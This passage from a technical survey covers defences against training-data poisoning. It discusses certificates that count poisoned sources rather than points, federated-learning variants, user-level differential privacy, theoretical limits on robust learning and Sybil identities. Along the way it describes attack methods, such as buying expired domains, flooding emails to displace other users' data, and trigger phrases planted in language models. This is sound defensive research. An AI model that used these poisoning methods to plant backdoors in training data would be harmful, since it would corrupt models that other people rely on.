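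This argument requires that the choice of points from one source not depend on any other source. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, point out that this is easy when every point has a single owner, because each owner's points can be selected separately. A developer can still break the rule by accident, for instance by setting the cap at the median size of all sources. Adding one source could then change the cap, and therefore which points are selected from every other source.

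Records with several owners are much harder to handle. An email belongs to its sender and its recipients, and a group photograph to everyone in it. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, show that finding the largest set of records that keeps every owner within the cap is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. They instead use a greedy rule that goes through the records one by one and keeps each unless one of its owners has already reached the cap.

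An attacker can make a rule like this drop other people's data. If the cap is 10 emails per person, an attacker can send 10 emails, each to 100 different people, and get them to the front of the queue. Each email takes one of the ten places of every recipient, so up to 1,000 genuine emails drop out. Counting the 10 emails added, one account can make up to 1,010 changes under a cap of 10. Each dropped email also frees a place for its other owners, which lets in another email, which may push out a third. As with the duplicate filter that goes through documents in a fixed order, one change can set off a chain with no fixed limit, so the formula ⌊k / c⌋ no longer holds.

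Ganesh and colleagues avoid this problem by using a definition of privacy that compares datasets with the same records and owners, differing only in the content of one user's records. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the difficulty of capping contributions in a stable way, but think realistic privacy attacks that exploit this gap are quite unlikely. The gap seems more serious for poisoning, since an attacker can easily create new records and choose who receives them.

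Web pages mostly avoid the problem, because a single domain serves each page. For domains, then, the cap works as the simple formula says.

### Splitting the data by source name

Deep Partition Aggregation hashes the content of each point to choose its part. If the developer instead hashes the name of the point's source, such as its web domain, everything from that source goes to the same part. An attacker who tampers with j sources then changes at most j parts, and the rest of the proof is the same. The certificate is still half the vote margin, rounded down, but it now counts sources instead of points.

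In the earlier example with 50 models, the stop sign had a certificate of nine points. If the developer had split the data by domain and got the same votes, the certificate would be nine domains. An attacker could buy nine expired domains with 7,000 images each and replace every image without changing the prediction. If the developer instead assigned each image to a part by hashing its content, images from one of those domains would reach nearly all 50 parts.

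A hijacked domain counts once, not twice, because its name stays the same when its content changes. A certificate for nine domains also covers any nine points, since those points come from at most nine domains. For the same votes, a certificate that counts sources is therefore always at least as good as one that counts points. But grouping data by source will usually make the votes closer, because the models learn from less varied data.

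The table compares the two kinds of hash for several of the attacks described earlier, using 500 parts. With that many parts, a certificate can cover changes to at most about 250 of them.

| Attack | Parts changed, hashing content | Parts changed, hashing the domain name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expired domain with 7,000 images | up to 500 | 1 |
| Edits that poison 250 Wikipedia articles | up to 500 | 1 |
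| Seven tarpits with 38 documents each | up to 266 | up to 7 |
| Comments on 250 pages, each on a different site | up to 500 | up to 250 |

Hashing the domain name helps most against attackers who concentrate their poison on a few domains. It helps much less against someone who comments on hundreds of other people's sites, because each of those domains then contains poison. Hashing the commenter's account wouldn't solve this for crawled pages, since each page is a single training point and often mixes text from many accounts.

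Levine and Feizi require the hash to depend only on the training sample. A source name meets that condition if the developer stores it as part of the sample and an attacker can't put somebody else's name on it. The domain that served a page is a good choice because the crawler can record it directly. Using the author's name printed on the page would be a mistake, since an attacker could sign 250 pages with 250 names and affect up to 250 parts.

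Splitting by source also makes caps safer. If the developer applies the cap separately inside each part, as with the duplicate filter earlier, the cap can be as high as 10,000 points without weakening the certificate. It is needed only to keep one big domain from crowding out the other data in its part.

Nobody appears to have published a certified model that splits web data by domain. The nearest proposal is the "source-based learning" in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024). It computes a separate training update from each source's data and combines the updates with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Security then depends on the fraction of sources that are malicious, however much data each supplies. But the method trains one shared model and doesn't certify individual predictions. The paper's analysis also suggests that attackers can still manipulate a model that has enough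 parameters, though the number required rises as honest sources supply more data.

### The version for federated learning

Researchers have built and tested this construction for *federated learning*, in which many *clients*, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the clients the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. A certificate that counts poisoned points is useless here, because one malicious client can poison all of its data, or skip the training and send any update.

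Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, made the client the unit. They drew random groups of clients, trained a separate model with each group, and let the models vote. If m of n clients are malicious, the chance that a group of s clients contains none of them is

q = C(n − m, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s clients from n. By the same worst-case reasoning as for bagging, the winner stays ahead if its lead, as a fraction of all votes, is greater than 2 × (1 − q).

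"Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients" divided the MNIST digits among 1,000 clients and trained 500 models with 10 clients each. If 20 clients are malicious, about 82% of possible groups contain none of them, so a prediction needs a lead of about 37 percentage points to be certified. The method certified 88% of test digits as correct against 20 malicious clients. Like the bagging certificate, this one is statistical, and the paper proves that its bound is the best possible in the same sense.

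The following year, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method with two variants. FLCert-P keeps the random groups. FLCert-D hashes each client's user ID to assign the client to one of a fixed number of non-overlapping groups. The server issues the ID at registration, and the client can't change it later. FLCert-D's certificate is deterministic and uses exactly Levine and Feizi's formula, with clients in place of points.

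With 500 groups, FLCert-D certified 81% of MNIST digits as correct even if 100 of the 1,000 clients are malicious. That is five times as many malicious clients as in the 2021 result, with accuracy seven percentage points lower. Much of the difference comes from smaller groups. Each group averages two clients and about 120 digits in total, so a malicious client spoils far fewer models. Such small groups work because MNIST is easy to learn from very little data.

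FLCert-P can tolerate slightly more malicious clients than FLCert-D. With two clients per group, 100 malicious clients can reach 20% of FLCert-D's fixed groups but only 19% of FLCert-P's random ones, because some random groups contain two of them. If all 500 models agree, FLCert-D certifies the prediction against about 250 malicious clients, and FLCert-P against about 270 after allowing for sampling error. However, FLCert-P needs many groups. With 20 groups on CIFAR-10, and with 15 on a dataset of movements recorded by 30 people's phones, its estimates were too imprecise to certify anything. When Cao and colleagues raised the number of groups for the phone data to 500, FLCert-P certified some predictions against up to eight malicious people out of the 30, but each phone had to take part in far more training.

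FLCert was also tested on next-word prediction using posts from 80,000 Reddit accounts, with an average of 247 posts each. Each account was one client. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a contributor certificate for web text, although the experiment simulated federated learning and covered a single site. With 500 groups, even a unanimous vote can tolerate only about 250 malicious accounts, or 0.3% of the total.

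FLCert doesn't have to require extra training from clients. On MNIST, FLCert-D reached 99% of its best certified accuracy when each client did only as much training as it would for one shared model. But whoever runs the finished system has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

The proof for FLCert-D requires only that each client affect one group, so it doesn't depend on the data staying on people's phones. A developer who holds all the data centrally could use the same proof for web domains by treating each domain as a client. The developer would also face a weaker attacker, who can change data but can't send false updates.

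### Differential privacy for whole users

Ordinary differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, while *user-level* differential privacy compares datasets that differ in all the records one user supplied, however many there are.

The standard federated algorithm does this by limiting the size of each user's update and adding random noise to their sum. Because of the limit, a user with a million poisoned points can't shift the model any further in one round than a user with ten can.

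A certificate follows in a few steps. Take δ = 0 for simplicity, and let A be the model's average confidence in the winning class and B its average confidence in the runner-up. Each user's data can change either figure by at most a factor of e^ε. If j users are malicious, A can therefore shrink to e^(−jε) × A and B can grow to e^(jε) × B. The winner stays ahead if A / B is greater than e^(2jε), which means that j must be less than ln(A / B) / 2ε. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* gives the version with δ, in which j must be less than

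(1 / 2ε) × ln[(A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

Xie and colleagues tested this with 200 users on a version of MNIST that has only zeros and ones. The best setting, ε = 0.63, still gave 97% accuracy without an attack and certified some predictions against about four malicious users. The number is so small because, at this ε and their δ of 0.0029, the formula allows at most four malicious users even when the prediction has complete confidence. A prediction with 99% confidence in one class and 1% in the other is safe from three.

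That is 2% of the users, compared with 10% for FLCert on all ten digits. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but voting among groups seems to give much larger certificates. Certifying private training doesn't take less computation either, since Xie and colleagues averaged 1,000 trained models to estimate the confidences. But private training also protects the users' privacy.

More privacy doesn't always give a larger certificate, because the extra noise lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. The best ε in these tests was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and about 0.22 for classifying posts from 805 Twitter accounts as positive or negative.

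The paper also covers *instance-level* privacy, in which the unit is a single training point. The formula is the same with points in place of users, so the same ε means very different things at the two levels. A user-level guarantee implies an instance-level one with the same ε and δ, because changing one point changes only one user's data. Deriving a user-level guarantee from an instance-level one requires group privacy, which soon leaves no useful guarantee for a user with many points. The two levels also assume different attackers. The user-level guarantee holds even if a malicious user sends an arbitrary update, because the server limits the updates and adds the noise. The instance-level guarantee relies on each user's device to add noise, so it covers only users who poison their data but still run the training program as intended.

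User-level certificates cover fewer malicious users when users' data differ more. Xie and colleagues found this by giving users increasingly unequal amounts of data and increasingly different mixtures of classes. They attribute the drop to lower accuracy, which narrows the gap between the top two classes. The best ε also changed, but not in a consistent direction. On MNIST it fell from 0.62 with evenly mixed data to 0.28 with moderately uneven data, then rose to 0.41 with more uneven data. A developer would therefore have to search for a good ε on each new dataset.

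Work on language models still uses several units. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, says that user-level privacy often gives the clearest and most meaningful guarantee. A developer can get it by keeping at most b examples per user. If b is 1, every method that protects single examples also protects users. If b is larger, the developer can use group privacy for b examples, which is the same contribution-cap approach as before.

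*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) estimates how well private models perform with different amounts of data and computing power. It notes that its experiments best represent user-level privacy with a fixed number of users, each of whom can supply unlimited text. In that setting, the data budget is the number of users, so more text from the same people doesn't increase it.

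*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trains a language model with 1.5 billion parameters under a guarantee that protects a smaller unit, the single prompt. The paper warns that a person who contributes many prompts gets only the weaker group guarantee, and that anyone using the method on confidential data may need a unit that matches the people at risk. A certificate based on the prompt-level guarantee would likewise be weaker against a poisoner who supplied 100 prompts.

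### How web documents are spread over domains

A certificate measured in sources can't exceed about half the number of sources, because every part needs at least one source. A company that buys data from 40 contractors can fill at most 40 parts, so its certificate can cover at most about 20 contractors. Web data comes from far more sources. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted about 14.7 million domains in a cleaned set of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl.

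But these domains differ greatly in size. Only 18,500 of them, or about one in 800, have more than 1,000 documents. The number of documents per domain follows Zipf's law, so a few domains are huge and a great many have hardly any documents.

This makes a cap on its own impractical for pretraining data. A cap of 1,000 documents per domain would leave almost every domain untouched, but covering one hijacked domain would require a certificate of 2,000 points, and so at least 4,000 models. With a cap of one document per domain, a certificate would cover half as many hijacked domains as points, but the dataset would shrink to at most 14.7 million documents. Splitting by domain name is much better because the size of a domain doesn't affect the proof.

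Unequal sources still make the parts unequal. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages and PDFs, gives a detailed breakdown by host. (Its developers count subdomains separately, so the concentration by domain would be at least as high.)

| | Web pages | PDFs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tokens from the top eight hosts | 33.4% | 12.6% |
| Share of documents from the same hosts | 4.5% | 12.1% |
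| Hosts that supply half of all tokens | 37 | 162 |

The largest host supplies 9.3% of the web-page tokens from only 0.09% of the documents, so its documents are on average about 100 times as long as the overall average. A cap on documents would hardly affect it, and a developer who wants balanced parts would have to cap tokens as well. If the web pages were split into 500 parts by host name, the part containing this host would hold at least 46 times as much text as the average part, yet its model would have only one vote. *RefinedGAW* keeps the address of every document, so users can cap, reweight or exclude the dominant hosts.

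Languages with little text online are an extreme case. The multilingual dataset *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from domains related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A certificate that counts poisoned domains would guarantee little for such a language, because most of the text would sit in a handful of parts and the models trained on the other parts would have very little to learn from.

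Wikipedia also shows that a domain can be too large a unit. The certificate counts both a single bad edit and a takeover of the whole encyclopaedia as one domain. This helps against an attacker who makes thousands of edits, but a vast amount of carefully checked text then influences just one vote in 500.

### How much accuracy the new unit costs

Hashing the content makes each part close to a random sample of the whole dataset, but hashing the source name keeps each website's or person's work together, so a part's model may be trained without any examples of some subjects. FLCert's experiments suggest how much this could lower certified accuracy. When each client had a different mix of digits, the best certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 74%, compared with the headline figure of 81%.

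Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Suppose a fraction ρ of the variation in some measurement is between groups. For estimating the average, s items from one group are then worth only

s / (1 + (s − 1) × ρ)

independent items. Ostendorff found that roughly half of the variation in the quality scores of web pages is between hosts. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 pages from one host are worth about two pages from different hosts. This applies only to estimating average quality. A language model surely learns much more from 1,000 pages than from two, but the formula shows how quickly further pages from the same site can lose value.

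Partition methods may also require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single classifier, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024).

Wettig and colleagues trained language models with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens would be enough for roughly 690 parts of that size, so a unanimous vote could tolerate about 345 hijacked domains. Training all 690 models would take about as much compute as training one model of the same size on the entire dataset, but every answer would require running all 690. The models would also be weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, their baseline model scored 30.3%. Models that each saw only a few subjects might do worse.

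Fine-tuning looks more promising because each model can start from the same pretrained model and needs far fewer examples. Ghitu and Wicker used 100 examples per part. A developer with at least 500 contractors could try the same design using contractors as the unit, although the certificate wouldn't cover poison in the pretraining data.

### How many bad sources could any defence tolerate?

Better methods might reduce these drawbacks, but there may be a limit that no defence can beat. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes one for points. Suppose the best possible learning method needs n clean points to answer a question accurately. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N points, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N / n poisoned points. It assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert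 and remove points.

If N / n of the N training points are poisoned, a random sample of n points contains one poisoned point on average. A random sample just large enough to learn from is therefore likely to include some poison.

Two theorems in the paper make this more precise. They apply when a question has different answers in two possible worlds, and a fraction d of the data would have to change to make one world look like the other. A learner needs at least about 1 / d points to tell which world it is in, and an attacker can make the two worlds indistinguishable by changing about d × N of the N training points. So the harder a question is to learn from clean data, the less poison it takes to corrupt the answer.

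The conjecture goes further than these theorems, and Wang and colleagues proved it only for three particular problems. In the first, the learner must match groups of items to their labels, and in the second, it must memorise unrelated facts. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points with a bell-curve distribution.

If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already close to the best possible defence. A developer can make each part just large enough for the best learner, which gives about N / n parts, and the vote tolerates changes to a fixed fraction of them. Larger certificates would then have to come from models that learn from less data. In the paper's test of this, adding standard image alterations, such as changes of colour and angle, to each model's training made it possible to use more and smaller parts. This doubled the number of poisoned points tolerated on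 CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

The paper doesn't discuss sources, so extending its reasoning to them is an inference, not a proved result. The two theorems hold for any kind of sample, so a sample could be an entire domain, provided that the domains are independent draws from a larger population. The tolerable number of bad sources would then be roughly the total number of sources divided by the number needed to learn the task.

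In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000,000 points from 10,000 sources, with 100 points each, and the best learner needs 1,000 points. By the conjecture, a defence can tolerate about 1,000 poisoned points. The limit for sources depends on how much they resemble one another:

- If every source is a random sample of the same material, ten sources supply enough points to learn from. A defence could then tolerate about 1,000 bad sources, with 100,000 points between them.
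- If all the points from one source teach the same thing, the learner needs 1,000 different sources. The limit falls to about ten bad sources, which together have only 1,000 points.

In the first case, the certified number stays the same when the unit changes from points to sources, so it covers 100 times as much poison. In the second case, the certificate covers ten sources with 100 points each, which is no more than the 1,000 points that a certificate in points could already cover. Real websites are presumably somewhere in between. They may be closer to the first case for grammar, which a model can learn from nearly any site, and closer to the second for specialised knowledge.

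Some facts appear on only one site. Whoever controls that site can change or delete the fact, and no other source can outvote them, no matter how the developer splits the data. A correct answer to a question about such a fact can't be certified unless the models can work it out from something else.

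## Does knowing the source make robust learning possible?

In theory, knowing the source does make robust learning possible. If an attacker controls a tenth of the points in a pooled dataset, no learning method can avoid some error, even with unlimited data. If the attacker instead controls a tenth of the sources, and the learning method can use each point's source, the error can get as close as one likes to the best possible. But the proof requires plenty of data from each source and assumes that honest sources all resemble one another, which websites don't.

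These results are about a model's average error over many inputs, which is a different promise from a certificate for one prediction.

### The limit for pooled data

The standard definition of successful learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner receives points drawn at random from a fixed distribution and picks one classifier from a given set. The set is PAC-learnable if, for any error margin ε and failure probability δ, enough data lets the learner come within ε of the best classifier's error with probability at least 1 − δ.

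Robust learning is impossible when a fixed fraction of the points is poisoned. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that if an attacker gets to replace each point with probability α, no learner can guarantee an error below α / (1 − α), even with unlimited data and computing power. If α is 10%, this limit is 11.1%.

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing which points to replace. The limit rises to 2α, or 20% in the same example.

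Suppose two labelling rules agree on everything except one road sign, which one rule calls "stop" and the other "yield", and 20% of all photographs show that sign. The attacker changes the label on half of those photographs, which is 10% of the data. The sign is then labelled "stop" and "yield" equally often, whichever rule is correct. Whichever label the learner predicts is wrong for 20% of all photographs under one of the two rules, and collecting more data doesn't help because the labels stay evenly split.

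With enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to these limits by searching for the candidate that agrees with the most points. However, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that this search usually takes too long to run.

The limits also assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that answers "stop" half the time and "yield" the other half does better in the worst case. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) calculates the exact improvement. Random answers halve Kearns and Li's limit, to 5.6% in the example, and lower the other limit from 20% to 15%, or to 10% if the learner already knows how often each kind of input occurs. More data doesn't lower these limits either.

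### How a learner can use the sources

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the limit disappears when the attacker corrupts whole sources and the learner is told which source each point came from. N sources supply m points each, all drawn from the same distribution. The attacker sees all the data, knows the learning method, and replaces everything in a fraction α of the sources, where α is less than half. The learner isn't told which sources are bad or how many there are. The learner works in three steps.

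1. **Compare the sources.** For every pair of sources, the learner measures each candidate classifier's error rate on both. The distance between the two sources is the largest difference it finds for any candidate.
2. **Filter.** It keeps a source if at least half of the other sources are within a set distance of it.
3. **Train.** It pools the points from the sources it kept and picks the candidate with the fewest errors on them.

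Honest sources are random samples from the same distribution, so each candidate has nearly the same error rate on all of them. More than half of the sources are honest, so with high probability all the honest ones pass the filter. A bad source can pass only if it is close to at least half of the others, at least one of which must be honest. Every candidate's error rate on a bad source that passes is therefore close to its true error rate, which limits how far the source can mislead the learner.

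Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error above that of the best candidate is at most

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m.

The first term is the usual error from limited data, with all the honest points pooled together. The second is the error added by the attack. A bad source can go unnoticed if it differs from the honest ones by no more than chance would explain, which is about 1/√m for a source of m points. Bad sources make up a fraction α of the total, so together they shift the result by about α/√m.

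The table shows the theorem's bounds, constants included, for an invented case with 1,000 candidate classifiers and 10% bad sources. The bounds hold with 95% probability and are in percentage points above the best candidate's error.

| Sources | Points per source | Limited data | Attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
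| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The last two rows both have 100 million points in total. Compared with the second row, having a hundred times as many sources barely changes the bound, while having a hundred times as many points per source cuts it to a tenth. The attack term rises slightly with more sources because a larger group of honest sources tends to include more unusual ones, which the filter has to allow for.

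An honest participant is still better off sharing data. The same kind of calculation gives a bound of 4.6 percentage points for someone who trains only on their own 10,000 points, compared with 2.2 for someone who joins 99 others, ten of whom are malicious.

Konstantinov and colleagues don't consider how much computation the filter needs. It has to find the largest difference over all candidates, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. The bound above also assumes that the attacker chooses sources independently of the data. If the attacker looks at everyone's data before choosing, as a buyer of expired domains might, the second term becomes α^(1/4)/√m. At α = 10%, this raises a factor of 0.1 to 0.56. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the increase is an artifact of their proof.

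### Why merging the sources first fails

An attacker who has to corrupt whole sources is weaker than one who can pick any points, so one might suspect that this alone explains the better result. Konstantinov and colleagues ruled that out. They proved that if a learner merges the sources and ignores where the points came from, the same attacker can give it at least a one-in-20 chance of an error above

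α / (8(1 − α)),

for any number of sources of any size. With 10% bad sources, that is 1.4%. The true limit is probably closer to Kearns and Li's 11%, since after merging the attacker's points are simply a tenth of the data.

The proof again uses one ambiguous input. For example, 100 sources might each supply 10,000 photographs, with an attacker controlling ten of the sources. If 5.6% of the honest photographs show a particular sign, labelled "stop", the 90 honest sources supply about 50,000 photographs of it. The attacker makes half of the other 100,000 photographs show the same sign labelled "yield", so each label appears on the sign about 50,000 times in the merged dataset.

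The same data are easy to interpret when they are grouped by source. Ninety sources give the label "stop" about 556 times each, and ten give the label "yield" 5,000 times each. Both labels have the same total number of votes, but nine times as many sources support "stop".

### Why more small sources need not help

The advantage disappears when an input is so rare that most sources don't contain it. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, under the worst attack, even a learner given the source of every data point has at least a one-in-20 chance of an error above α / (8m). This bound doesn't depend on the number of sources, so adding more sources of the same size can't reduce it to zero.

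Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sources of 100 photographs each, 1,000 of the sources are bad, and only one honest photograph in 2,000 shows the sign. The honest sources then contain about 450 photographs of the sign, nearly all in different sources. The attacker copies each of those sources in full, changing only the sign's label from "stop" to "yield", and fills the remaining bad sources with ordinary photographs. Nothing in the data then shows which source in each pair is the copy.

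The limit is only 0.0125% because the sign is so rare. With one point per source, it would be 1.25%, close to the limit for merged data, as expected when each source is a single point. Facts that appear on only a few websites are a special case of this problem, because an attacker who controls enough sites can match the honest ones.

The guarantee improves in proportion to 1/√m, while the limit improves in proportion to 1/m, so a better learner might need less data per source than the table suggests.

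### Estimating frequencies from untrusted batches

The same effect appears in a simpler problem, where the learner only estimates how often each outcome occurs. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of using data from millions of phones to learn which word people mean by a given typo. Each phone supplies a batch of m samples, too few to learn from alone, and a fraction α of the phones may send anything.

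The error is the sum, over all outcomes, of the gaps between the estimated and true probabilities. If the learner ignores the batches, an attacker can force an error of at least α, as Jain and Orlitsky (2019) show with a two-outcome example in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*. If the learner uses the batches, and the honest phones all follow the same distribution, Qiao and Valiant's method reduces the error to a constant times α/√m. No method can guarantee an error below α/√(2m), even with infinitely many batches. For α = 10% and batches of 100, this limit is 0.007, compared with 0.1 if the learner ignores the batches.

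In Jain and Orlitsky's simplest example, one of three large batches is malicious. Averaging the two most similar batches gives a good estimate, because a malicious batch can be in that pair only if it closely resembles an honest one.

Qiao and Valiant's main method takes time exponential in the number of outcomes, and its guarantee covers only α below 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky's method runs in polynomial time and has a proof for α up to 0.4. For a given set of outcomes, it calculates the fraction of each batch that falls in the set and takes the median across batches. Batches far from the median get a high score. The method then deletes batches at random, with higher-scoring batches more likely to be deleted, until the total score is low. Each deleted batch is malicious with probability at least 95%.

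Given enough batches, the error is then at most a constant times α√(log(1/α)/m). The constant in the theorem is 100, so at α = 10% the guarantee is better than the limit for pooled samples only when batches have more than about 23,000 samples. The method did much better than this in simulations with up to 49% malicious batches, where it ran in a fraction of a second and was nearly as accurate as a method that knew which batches were malicious.

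### When honest sources differ

Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. This might be roughly true of contractors who label random batches from one pile of photographs, but it is false of web domains, since a site about mushrooms has very little in common with a site about cars.

The filter depends on this assumption. In the example with 100 sources of 10,000 points, it accepts differences of up to about 5.6 percentage points in a candidate's error rate. If a classifier is good at mushrooms and bad at cars, its error rate would differ by far more than that between the two sites, although both are honest. If most sites specialise, few will be within that margin of half the others, and the filter may discard nearly everything. More data per site makes this worse, because the filter then accepts only smaller differences.

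A developer could loosen the filter, but this would also let bad sources differ more. If the filter accepted differences of 50 percentage points, then by the reasoning in the proof, a tenth of the sources could add as much as ten points of error. More data would not reduce this error.

The results on batches make the cost explicit. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest batch to come from a distribution that differs from the target by up to η. In Jain and Orlitsky's statement of the result, the error can't then be guaranteed below

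η + α/√(2m).

Larger batches shrink only the second term. If η is 0.2, an error of 0.2 may remain even with unlimited data, and knowing the sources helps little when α is much smaller than η.

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) studies a stronger kind of difference, in which honest users see different inputs but agree on the correct label for each one. The learner has to be accurate for every honest user. Qiao proved that a single malicious user can make this impossible if everyone has to share one classifier. Suppose one website says that an obscure medicine works, another lists it as ineffective, and no other site mentions it. One of the two sites is lying. A shared model can agree with only one of them, and more data from the other sites won't help identify the honest one.

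The task becomes possible again if each user can have a separate classifier, because the learner can give each of the two sites a model that agrees with that site's data. The honest site then has an accurate model, and the other site's model doesn't matter. For n users, a fraction α of them malicious, Qiao's method needs about αn + ln n times as much data as learning for one user, up to a constant factor and provided that the classification task is complex enough relative to n. With 1,000 users, ten of them malicious, that is about 17 times as much data, instead of the 1,000 times needed to learn for each user separately. However, the method searches through exponentially many groups of users, and Qiao conjectures that no fast method can do nearly as well.

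Separate classifiers suit Qiao's example, speech recognition on people's phones, but they don't help a developer who trains one language model for everybody. Qiao's negative result is about accuracy for every honest source. It doesn't contradict Konstantinov and colleagues, because a model that is wrong about one medicine can still have high average accuracy.

Another limit holds for any mixture of sources and any deterministic training method. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, consider some bad outcome, such as the trained model misclassifying one particular photograph. Training on randomly drawn clean data leads to this outcome with probability μ. An attacker who controls a random fraction q of the sources can raise the probability, on average over which sources those are, to at least

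μ^(1 − q).

For a tenth of the sources, this raises 50% to 54%, 10% to 12.6%, and 1% to 1.6%. For half of the sources, it raises 1% to 10%.

The attacker doesn't need false labels. When it is a corrupted source's turn to supply a point, the attacker draws a realistic one, simulates how the rest of data collection and training might go, and submits the point if the simulation ends in the bad outcome. Otherwise the attacker draws again. The source could have produced each submitted point honestly, so inspecting points one by one wouldn't expose the attack.

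This also fits with Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem. If every source has enough data that a bad outcome is practically impossible without an attack, then μ is close to zero, and so is μ^(1 − q) when q is small. However, the formula gives only the minimum damage, and attackers who use false labels may do much more.

### Average error and single predictions

A low average error doesn't guarantee a low error on the inputs an attacker cares about. At the poisoned fraction in Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.00016%, even the limit of 2α for pooled data is only about 0.0003%. A model could meet a strict guarantee on average error and still respond to the trigger phrase every time, because ordinary inputs almost never contain it. The multi-source theorem has the same gap, since it covers only new inputs from the honest distribution.

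A certificate counted in domains covers such an attack if it is computed for a prompt that contains the trigger. Its proof doesn't require honest domains to resemble one another, so differences between them can make certificates smaller, as in FLCert's experiments, but can't make them invalid.

The PAC guarantee limits how often the model is wrong, which a single certificate does not do. Certified accuracy also limits the error rate on a given set of test inputs. But a bound on average error, such as the PAC guarantee, can't be turned into a certificate for a chosen input.

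Voting by source can also get past the limit for pooled data. Suppose a separate model is trained on each of 100 sources to choose between two labels, ten sources are malicious, and each honest source's model is wrong on a fraction e of inputs. For the vote to go wrong or tie, at least 50 models must choose the wrong label, including at least 40 of the 90 honest ones. This can happen on at most 90e / 40 = 2.25e of inputs. If a perfect rule exists and every source has enough data to learn it, e and the vote's error both approach zero. Konstantinov and colleagues' method makes better use of the data because it trains on all the sources it keeps together, rather than on each one separately, but it doesn't certify individual answers.

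Mahloujifar and colleagues' result also limits certificates. Suppose that random variation in the clean data makes a model misclassify a certain photograph 10% of the time. An attacker who controls a tenth of the sources can raise this to at least 12.6%. If the sources draw their data independently, the model's answer can be both correct and certified against such an attacker for at most 87.4% of possible clean datasets. If the share were higher, the attack could not succeed as often as the theorem guarantees.

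Source labels therefore improve average error most where attackers may control a sizeable share of similar sources that each supply plenty of data, such as four of 40 contractors labelling the same kind of data. On the open web, five or six expired domains make up only about one in a million of the domains in LAION-400M. At that fraction, the limit that poisoning places on average error is negligible even when the data is pooled, and the greater danger is a targeted attack that doesn't show up in the average.

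## What if one attacker holds many domains or accounts?

A certificate that covers nine poisoned domains holds no matter who owns them, but one attacker may own ten. Conversely, millions of people write on GitHub or Reddit, and each site counts as a single domain. Sites also copy text from each other, so an attacker can change the content of domains they have never accessed.

### Sybil identities

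*Sybil identities* are sources that appear separate but are run by one party. The standard analysis is *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which concerns peer-to-peer networks. These networks often keep copies of a file on several computers in case some are hostile, but this doesn't help if one party runs all of those computers. Douceur asked how participants who know each other only through messages could tell whether two identities belong to different parties.

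One way to check whether identities belong to different parties is to test them. A test can show that two identities are separate only if it requires something a single party couldn't do, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with the computing power of 50 ordinary participants can still pass as 50. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computers for each test and create any number of identities.

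The other way is to let accepted identities vouch for new ones. Suppose each newcomer needs ten accepted identities to vouch for it. An attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can exploit honest participants who don't coordinate. If there are 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can divide them into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn, which gets all 100 identities accepted.

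Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, large systems can't rule out Sybil identities, which are multiple identities controlled by one attacker, unless everyone has nearly equal resources and all identities are tested at once. Those conditions are unrealistic. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, about half of which either recommend certification or describe the problem without solving it.

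Domain registries stop two parties from holding the same name, but they let one party hold as many names as it pays for. The fee is therefore the main obstacle to holding many domains, and free accounts have no fee. Paid contractors are easier to count because the company hiring them can check identity documents, though a contractor could still lend a verified account to someone else.

If one attacker can hold up to g sources, a certificate of k sources covers only ⌊k / g⌋ attackers. A certificate of nine domains covers three attackers with three domains each, but not one attacker with ten. The developer has to estimate g, because it can't be determined from the proof or the training data.

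### Seven bylines, one operation

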